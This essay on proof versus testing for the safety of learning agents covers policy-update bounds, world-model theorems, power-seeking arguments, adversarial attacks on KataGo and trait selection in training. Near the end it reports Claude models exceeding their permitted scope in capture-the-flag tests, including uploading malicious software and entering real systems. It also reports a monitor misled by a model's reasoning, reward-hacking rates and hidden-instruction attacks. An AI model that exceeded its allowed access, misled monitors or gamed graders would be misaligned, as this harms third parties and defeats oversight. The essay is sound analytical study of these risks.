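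The limit in their robot experiments was a KL divergence of 0.01, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Even if that limit held in every state, d could be as large as about 0.07. At that value of d, with γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the penalty would be nearly 200 and the largest possible surrogate gain about 14.

TRPO nevertheless tended to improve steadily, and it learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. An older method that used a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues also tested TRPO with a limit on the largest change, which they could compute only for the task of balancing a pole on a cart. TRPO learned somewhat more slowly with this limit than with the limit on the average change, and they concluded that the two have a similar effect. This is some evidence that one of the three departures does little harm, but it comes from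 a single easy task.

Later theory closed part of the gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved a bound that penalises the average change in the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* derived a limit on how much a single trust region step can reduce the return, which is weaker than a guarantee of improvement. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), approximation errors can corrupt updates even with unlimited data, and Kakade and Langford's method still has no version for approximators such as neural networks that keeps its guarantee at every step.

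PPO, the more widely used successor to TRPO, has no hard limit on how far an update can change the policy. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old and stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* that this removes the incentive to leave the range but does not keep the policy inside it. An update made for one state can still change the probabilities in another because all states share the same weights.

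Even if PPO kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful. That range allows a d of 0.1, which gives a penalty of 396 for the same γ and M. The ratio bound is also too loose, since 1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100. The evidence that PPO learns steadily therefore comes from experiments. The theorem explains why small steps are sensible but doesn't guarantee any particular step.

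*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses the same bound for language-model agents. It draws the usual conclusion that raising the surrogate gain improves the true return as long as the policy doesn't change too much. For long runs, the allowed change can be very small.

### Safe policy improvement and learned representations

Safe policy improvement methods guarantee, at a stated confidence level, that the new policy is not much worse than the old one. Most of them estimate an MDP from a fixed dataset, consider every MDP close enough to the estimate, and look for a policy that does at least about as well as the old one in all of them. One variant changes the policy only where the data contain enough examples. If a log holds 1,000 detours and three ledge crossings, this variant leaves the robot's use of the ledge unchanged. *Provably Good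 Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) shows that cautious updates can, in certain settings, find roughly the best policy among those the data cover. Delgrange and colleagues argue that the classical methods are impractical for inputs such as images, because they need more data as the number of state-action pairs grows, and most pairs never appear in the data.

DeepSPI works while the agent is still collecting experience. Its first theorem does not depend on the agent's representation. The theorem covers finite MDPs and requires every update to keep the ratio of new to old probabilities between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. If each update picks the policy with the highest average advantage within that range, the return never falls and converges to the best possible. Leaving the policy unchanged in a state gives an average advantage of zero, so the best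 permitted choice gives at least zero in every state, and the performance difference lemma then implies that the return cannot fall. The guarantee includes no penalty because the theorem assumes exact advantages and a policy that can be adjusted in each state separately.

A deep network can't do that. It first compresses its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and two states with the same representation get the same action probabilities. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors, the second only one time in ten, and its network represents them identically because its current policy earns the same in both. A new action would earn 2 in the first corridor and lose 20 in the second. The robot will mostly see the action succeed, but taking it in both corridors earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. The new action is worth taking only once the network represents the two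 corridors differently.

To cover such cases, Delgrange and colleagues have the agent learn a world model, which predicts rewards and next states from the representation. Their main theorem states that the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model, minus

N · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ).

N is the average episode length under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the world model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the old policy's data. K limits how fast the predicted return can change between nearby representations. D is the largest ratio of new to old probabilities and must be below 1/γ.

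L_R, L_P and K all depend on the learned representation, so two networks with identical action probabilities in every state can get different guarantees from this theorem, even though their true return is the same. The theorem is therefore not representation-agnostic in the sense of the earlier results, although applying it doesn't require analysing the policy's individual weights. Designers can estimate the errors L_R and L_P from runs and limit K through the world model's architecture.

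The bound is also hard to make useful on long tasks. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and episodes of 100 steps, D must be below 1.0101, a much tighter range than PPO's. Suppose D is 1.005, the representation has finitely many values, and the world model predicts rewards perfectly and next states with an average error of 0.1%. Delgrange and colleagues' general formula then gives K = 200, and the amount to subtract is about 6,000, even though no policy can earn more than 100.

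DeepSPI, like PPO, discourages large policy changes but doesn't forbid them. Its main novelty is that it subtracts the world model's prediction errors from the advantages before clipping. If it minimized these errors as a separate training goal, improving the representation could push the policy out of the permitted range.

In a small maze built like the two corridors, PPO's network merged the two critical cells and got a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI separated them and got about 8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI had better overall scores than PPO and a PPO variant that learned a world model without the same restriction. These results support the idea that the representation and the policy should change together, but high scores don't show that the bound was ever tight enough to guarantee an improvement. Delgrange and colleagues also tried training the policy entirely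 on runs imagined by the world model, where their theorem would be most useful. That version learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than ordinary PPO's.

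## What can behaviour alone prove about what an agent knows or seeks?

The theorems so far bound what an agent will do. Other theorems let us infer what an agent knows or seeks from what it can already do or from how it was trained. They also assume nothing about the network.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it achieves many different multi-step goals nearly as often as possible. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a) whose error stays within a known limit. AI researchers have long disputed whether intelligent behaviour needs a world model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can react to what it senses without storing a description of the world.

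The environment in the theorem is a finite MDP without a reward function. It has at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and an agent can reach any state from any other. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as input and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of instructions, such as "be in this state next" or "take this action eventually", or several such sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the length of its longest sequence.

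An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best policy's. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy would achieve 80% of the time.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose someone carries the robot back to the start whenever it reaches the goal or falls. The detour reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and a tester wants to know whether the robot's policy reflects that. The tester gives the robot the task of taking the detour 25 times and reaching the goal either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first move, which doesn't count as an attempt. It takes the ledge to choose "at most k" or the detour to choose "more than k".

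The robot cannot influence how many of the 25 attempts succeed, so it can only do well by choosing the likelier option.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 13 | 65.5% | 34.5% |

The tester asks about k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, notes the first k at which the robot chooses "at most k", and divides that k by 25. A perfect agent switches at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

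For an imperfect agent, let X be the number of successes in N attempts. Its mean is NP and its standard deviation is σ = √(NP(1 − P)). If the agent chooses "at most k", its chance of success is at most Pr(X ≤ k), and this must be at least 1 − δ times the chance of the other option. Hence

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that X falls t or more below its mean to at most σ² / (σ² + t²). Together, the two inequalities imply that k is at most σ/√(1 − δ) below the mean. Applying the same argument to the agent's previous choice, "more than k − 1", shows that k is at most σ/√(1 − δ) above the mean.

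A goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, one for the first move and two for each attempt. Dividing by N gives Richens and colleagues' bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. The bound is loose here. At depth 51, a robot with this failure rate would still have to switch at 12 or 13, so the estimate would be off by only 0.02.

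### What the theorem guarantees about knowledge

The method is black-box because the tester needs only the agent's answers. It proves that the policy holds enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the network has a part that predicts the next state, or that the agent consults such predictions when it acts. A lookup table from goals and histories to actions would "contain" the same model. Brooks could therefore be right about how agents choose their actions, but an agent competent at deep goals must still learn the information that a model of its environment would hold. The theorem also implies that no agent, however it is trained, will be reliable on long and varied goals in an environment too complicated to learn accurately.

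The guarantee is weakest for rare events. The detour ends in a fall with probability 0.01, so the robot has a 60.5% chance of completing 50 detours without falling. Even a perfect agent therefore chooses "at most 0 falls", and the tester's estimate is zero. For a hazard with a probability of one in a million, the estimate would stay at zero until the questions covered about 690,000 attempts. An agent can be very competent at ordinary goals without its choices showing that it has learned about a rare disaster.

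Behaviour reveals less about what an agent knows if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. When asked to be at the goal after one move, the robot picks the ledge whether the two routes succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. Its choice shows which route is better but not how likely either is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract a useful bound on any transition probability from such an agent, even a perfect one.

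They also tested the method on trained agents. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of at most 4%, the mean error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. This happened even though the agents badly violated the theorem's premise, which limits the failure rate on every goal, not just the average. The method therefore seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires, but only the proof covers untested agents.

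### Random agents and uneven agents

Language models usually choose with some randomness, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and to agents that see only part of the state. For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, and we can't learn anything about what it knows from its choices.

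Covering random policies makes the bound looser. For the same probability of 0.5 and failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.189 with 25 attempts and 0.079 with 100. Cifuentes also strengthens the theorem by simplifying the goals. The goal "at most k successes" combines a huge number of possible sequences of successes and failures. He shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n.

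The premise of a single failure rate for all goals is harder to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any suboptimal, memoryless, deterministic policy will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of reaching each sub-goal has 37% of the best possible chance of reaching 100 sub-goals in sequence, and under 1% for 500.

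This doesn't affect the bound at a fixed depth such as 51, and the proof doesn't cover agents with memory. But it weakens one of Richens and colleagues' more striking conclusions, that even an agent that usually fails must have a highly accurate model if its goals are deep enough, because few real agents could meet that conclusion's premise.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, so an agent can pass on the transitions that matter and fail elsewhere. Their tester asks the robot to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With 25 attempts, their bound for the same example is 0.055, about half the original bound. At this failure rate, their bound never falls below 0.031, so the original bound is tighter when the goal includes more than about 250 attempts.

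The algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether that probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. It therefore cannot certify an agent's knowledge of an environment that nobody has modelled.

### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

In all these tests, the tester sets the goal. Working out an unknown goal from behaviour is harder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both aims produce the same behaviour on the training levels, so behaviour on those levels cannot show which aim the agent has learned.

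In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask how many of the goals an agent might have would lead it to do a certain thing.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off or enter a hall that leads to three rooms. It stays in whichever final state it reaches, and it is patient enough that only the reward of that state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off" and the three rooms in 24 ways. In six of these, "off" has the highest reward. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best policy is to stay on and enter the hall.

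This works by symmetry, since swapping the rewards of "off" and a room turns a reward function that favours switching off into one that favours the hall. The general theorem applies when the final states available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. In that case, ties aside, at least half of the relabelled versions of any reward function favour the action with more options.

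Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best return an agent can get from there. If the rewards for "off" and the three rooms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best return averages 0.5 from "off" and 0.75 from the hall, because from the hall the robot can pick the best of the three rooms.

The theorem guarantees the count of reward functions, but that count depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the robot could switch itself off in four different places and the modeller treated each as a separate state, four sevenths of the reward functions would favour switching off. The theorem also does not show that power-seeking is harmful, since even entering a hall counts as "power-seeking" in this sense. Concluding that an AI system would resist its operators requires a further argument that its real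 options have the same structure.

### Are trained agents like that?

Critics object that trained agents are not optimal and that nobody picks reward functions at random. Engineers could deliberately choose one of the six orders that favour switching off.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) answer the point about optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* by replacing optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing a decision rule's target can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose one of the four final states has a reward of 2 and the others 0, and the robot picks each state with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. It switches itself off with probability 71% if "off" has the reward of 2, and 9.6% otherwise. The robot picks a state with no reward 29% of the time, so it isn't optimal, but it is more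 likely than not to switch itself off for only one of the four possible targets.

*Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. These goals can differ in situations the agent never encountered, because it received no rewards there. If the agent learns one of these goals at random and then faces a new choice about being shut down, the counting argument applies again, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

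Much of the argument depends on the words "at random", but learning favours some goals over others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments and identified salient features as a driver of their behaviour there. If a switch-off button is conspicuous in training and pressing it earns reward, an agent may well learn to press it, even if many other goals would also have fitted.

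Turner later wrote that he sometimes thought of retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what training produces. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires favour options that leave more choices open, but he judged this to be only weak support for predictions of catastrophe. The theorems are best read as a reason not to assume that an unspecified goal will be harmless, but estimating how likely an agent is to seek power requires a theory of what training selects.

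### How traits spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out such a theory. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several models and training pipelines.

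*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tackles the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. Let s be an output's score for some trait and w the output's new probability divided by its old one, the same ratio that limited policy changes in the previous section. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) + average of w·Δs,

where both terms use the old policy's probabilities. The covariance measures selection: outputs with the trait became more or less common. The other term measures transmission, and Δs is the change in the score of the same output.

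Training can make a trait more common even if the trait earns no reward. Suppose the coin-tossing robot beeps on 80% of its ledge crossings and 20% of its detours, and beeping never affects its reward. It takes each route half the time, so it beeps half the time. Training then raises the probability of the ledge from 0.50 to 0.55. The ratio of new to old probability, w, is 1.1 for the ledge and 0.9 for the detour, and the covariance between w and beeping is 0.03. The robot therefore now beeps 53% of the time.

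The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any update to any network, provided the old policy gave some probability to every output the new one can produce. If the trait is a property of the output, such as a beep, Δs is zero and a tester needs only the output probabilities. If the trait is a pattern in the network's activations, Δs matters and the tester also needs access to those activations.

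But the equation explains a change only after the fact, because w depends on the new policy. Predicting w requires assumptions about how reward changes probabilities. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests such predictions on a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each action. As expected, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became less common. It then tests how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models, where an update aimed at one output also shifts others.

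Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader scores and doing that.

A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose each strategy has a weight, and each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in that round's environment. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment, but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local habit, such as "run right".

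| 20 rounds of training | Doublings of reward-seeking | Doublings of each habit | Reward-seeking : habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 20 | 20 | 1 : 1,000 |
| Split over two | 20 | 10 | about 1 : 1 |
| Split over ten | 20 | 2 | about 262 : 1 |

The blog post *Physics of RL* had reached the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

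The calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much as each habit, that lessons from one environment carry over to the others, and that rare strategies get reinforced as readily as common ones. The last assumption often fails, because an agent has to try a strategy before reward can strengthen it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the result depends on the strategies a model has when training starts. The behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also accounts for the starting point. In that model, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, but its starting probability matters too. Redwood uses an AI's "motivations" to predict outputs from inputs and makes no claim about any mechanism inside.

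There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. The experiment separates seeking reward from doing what users or developers want, which ordinary tests would confuse. But it follows a single run, and it doesn't test the prediction about variety because it doesn't compare varied training with narrow training.

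High reward also doesn't show that an agent seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can change which motivations training favours. With inoculation prompting, for instance, they tell the model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that a well-meaning model can earn the reward without learning to disobey.

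## When does a proof tell more than testing, and when less?

The robot that tosses a coin between the ledge and the detour falls in 7.3% of its runs. A tester who watches 150 runs will see about 11 falls, which gives an upper bound of 11.9% at 95% confidence by the Clopper–Pearson formula. The upper bound calculated from the robot's MDP is lower, at 10%, even though it covers every policy the robot could have. The tester needs about 400 runs, with 29 falls, to get a bound below 10%.

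Test runs can expose errors in a model that a proof assumes is correct. Suppose the engineers misjudged the ledge, and the robot falls off it 20% of the time instead of 10%. The coin-tossing robot then falls in 13.9% of its runs, so the ceiling of 10% is false, but the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. In 400 test runs, the robot would fall about 56 times. If its true failure probability were 10% or less, the chance of so many falls would be under 1%.

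| | Proof for all policies | Exact check by querying | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every policy, tested or not | The policy queried | The policy tested, in situations like the tests |
| Assumes | The model of the environment is right | The same, and the policy answers as it did when queried | The runs are independent and typical of real use |
| Main cost | Building the model | Building the model and querying every reachable state | Running the agent, including its failures |
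| Has to be redone after | A change in the environment | A change in the environment or the policy | A change in the environment or the policy |
| Result for the coin-tossing robot | At most 10% | 7.3% | At most 11.9% after 150 runs with 11 falls |

Running times can differ enormously even within one small task. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. PREMAP, which still proves what it reports, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Accepting an incomplete map therefore saved much more time than giving up proof. For guarantees about whole runs, no standard set of benchmark problems exists, so nobody can yet compare running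 times in this way.

### What a wrong model costs

Suppose that, for every state and action, the true probabilities of the next states differ from the model's by at most e in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The failure probability over T steps is then off by at most Te. To prove this, we can run the true environment and the model side by side:

1. Start both in the same state and give the policy the same random choices in both. As long as the two histories agree, it takes the same action in both.
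2. The two distributions over next states overlap except for a share of at most e. We can therefore match the next states with probability at least 1 − e.
3. After T steps, the two runs have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is at most Te.
4. If they have not separated, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most Te.

This holds for any policy, including one with memory, so the highest failure probability over all policies is also off by at most Te. Baheri and Wei's allowance for an imperfect list of facts, Tη/2, has the same form, because their η is a total difference and e is half of such a difference.

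On the misjudged ledge, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.1 too high in the model and the chance of a fall is 0.1 too low, so e is 0.1. A robot that always takes the ledge makes one move, and its failure probability is 10% in the model but 20% in reality. The difference is exactly Te, so no smaller bound can hold in general. The lowest possible failure probability stays at 2.0%, because the safest policy never uses the ledge. A filter that forbids the ledge would also keep its guarantee.

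Other errors do much less damage than the bound allows. Suppose the detour reaches the goal with probability 0.45 instead of 0.50 and leads back to the start with probability 0.54 instead of 0.49. Then e is 0.05, so over ten moves Te is 50 percentage points. But the chance of a fall on the detour rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, because the error just makes the robot retry the detour more often.

For a task of 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 per step can put the calculated failure probability off by up to 63 percentage points. Keeping it within one point requires a per-step error of no more than about 0.00001. If the error comes from an accident that the engineers left out of their model, they need about 300,000 accident-free observations of an action in a given state to show, at 95% confidence, that the accident is that rare there. A tester could use the same number of steps to watch 300 whole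 runs and, if none failed, bound the tested policy's failure probability at 1% with the same confidence. The engineers need that many observations for every state and action, but their result covers every policy.

Without a time limit, Te gives no bound. Under a model that leaves out earthquakes, a robot that stands still has zero probability of failing. But if each step brings a fixed chance, however small, of an earthquake that topples the robot, it eventually falls with probability 1.

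Test results are subject to the same error when conditions change. If the robot moves to a new building whose transition probabilities differ from the old ones by at most e, then by the same argument its failure probability can change by up to Te. Testing has the advantage only where the tests are run, because the results there don't depend on anyone writing down the probabilities correctly.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) objects that methods for proving safety during training either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale. In his example, a warehouse robot trains in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. He proposes that the agent keep measuring how well its model fits and treat such routes as uncertified until it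 has enough data. The paper sets out a research agenda and presents no experiments for it.

### The property proved and the harm people care about

Even with a perfect model, a proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down. Let B be the event that the agent breaks that requirement. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(B) + P(harm without B),

and the proof bounds only the first term. Suppose the robot carries medicine in a hospital, and the harm that matters is a patient going without it. If the robot falls on 2% of its trips and takes the medicine to the wrong ward on another 5%, up to 7% of patients go without. The proof about falls is correct and leaves out most of the problem.

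A formal requirement can fail to capture what engineers want in ways that are easy to miss. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must repeatedly visit two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. A robot that first enters the break room after ten years can still meet this requirement. Engineers can add a deadline, but a proof cannot show that they chose a good one.

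A tester can notice harms that nobody had formalised. A nurse who watches the hospital robot for a week will probably see it deliver medicine to the wrong ward. But this works only if somebody looks, and a buyer who recorded only completed tasks would have missed that the simulated walker exceeded its safety budget.

A proof can also reveal a hazard that testing misses. In Baheri and Wei's file system, the competent agent did equally well behind all five filters, and only a worst-case calculation showed that two of them gave no protection.

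### An opponent that ordinary games leave out

In a well-studied case from the board game Go, an excellent record hid a serious weakness. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not read the network's weights.

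The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computers. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead before each move), and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the defended version without search.

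Even with enough search to be superhuman, KataGo lost over 97% of its games to the adversary, and it still lost 72% when it examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better Go. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

In a test run, the opponent counts as part of the environment. If KataGo won 3 million independent games against ordinary opponents, a tester could correctly conclude that its chance of losing to such opponents was at most one in a million. That bound would not apply to an opponent who deliberately builds rings of stones. Self-play has a similar gap, because the program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spot.

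The rules of Go are known exactly, so a proof about KataGo would have no model error. But a proof that KataGo never loses from a winning position would be hard to produce, because it would have to cover every reply an opponent could make, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that mathematicians have not rigorously solved even a 6 × 6 board, which is much smaller than the standard 19 × 19 board.

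Training an adversary falls between ordinary testing and proof. It is a form of what Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, searching for a case that breaks a requirement. Finding one proves that the requirement can be broken, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such case exists.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training games. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an adversary and retrained KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

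| Defended version | Attack | Positions searched per move by KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
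| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional network was not the cause. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the version it beat.

Known attacks are not a fair sample of future ones, because an attacker chooses the next attack after seeing the defence. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, so anyone who tested it against every known attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. A human player would have found the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to defend against.

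The defences helped somewhat, as the new adversaries won less often against the strongest search settings than the original adversary had against the undefended program. Wu says in the undated interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

### A sealed environment that was open

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, tests in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open.

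In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. A later search found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

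A proof could have failed here for the same reason. Suppose engineers had modelled the test environment as an MDP in which no action leads outside. The probability of reaching a real system would then be zero under every policy, and the proof would be valid. In reality, a single network request could get out. For that action e was close to 1, so Te allowed any failure probability after one step.

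A proof would at least have made "no action leads outside" an explicit premise, which someone could have checked by trying to open a connection, without knowing anything about the model being tested. But the tests left records. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, and staff found the fourth only when they discovered transcripts that the first review had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

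The first review found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. The runs reviewed came from different models and exercises, so this rate is not the failure probability of any one model, but it does show how little a short test can reveal. A tester who watched 300 of these runs would probably have seen no break-in and could have correctly bounded the rate at 1%, but real companies would still have been attacked.

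The two accounts also show how hard it can be to interpret test runs. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic revised this view in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

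Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built such exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Those figures are hard to apply to the real world. The program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. More runs would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show what the models would do on the real internet.

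In another test, a monitor that read both the model's actions and its reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A filter that uses only facts about the environment, like Baheri and Wei's, cannot be misled by the model's reasoning. But it would have made the same mistake if one of those facts had been "this network is isolated".

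### Conduct without a formula

Some important behavior has no definition precise enough for a theorem. One example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. A filter can forbid particular tricks, such as editing the tests that grade a program, but proving that an agent never cheats would require a formal definition of doing each task honestly.

Testers can still measure cheating, because people or other models can judge the results. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks, including a reward hacking benchmark with 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. The rate was 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8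 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

Even the lowest rate may be too high for an agent that works all day. Gray Swan, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets a target "very close to 0%" because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. With 100 independent opportunities a day, an agent that has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each one has a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. If the chance on each is 4.1%, the daily chance rises to 98%.

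These rates describe the 25 scenarios and may not carry over to other kinds of work. If the scenarios were a random sample of all tasks and a model had cheated in none of them, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it would cheat in fewer than 11.3% of new scenarios. Repeating each scenario makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't make the scenarios more varied. The differences between the best and worst models are far too large for chance to explain, but the exact rate a user will see remains uncertain.

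A proof about a model's output is also weak evidence about the model itself. In Gross's November 2026 study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote small networks whose success probabilities were provably the highest possible. In another of Gray Swan's tests, attackers who hid instructions in material given to the same model succeeded 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These results are compatible because Storm checked the networks, not the model that wrote them. An operator could reasonably trust the networks and still refuse to let the model read the operator's email, where attackers could hide instructions.

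### Could proof be the basis of AI safety?

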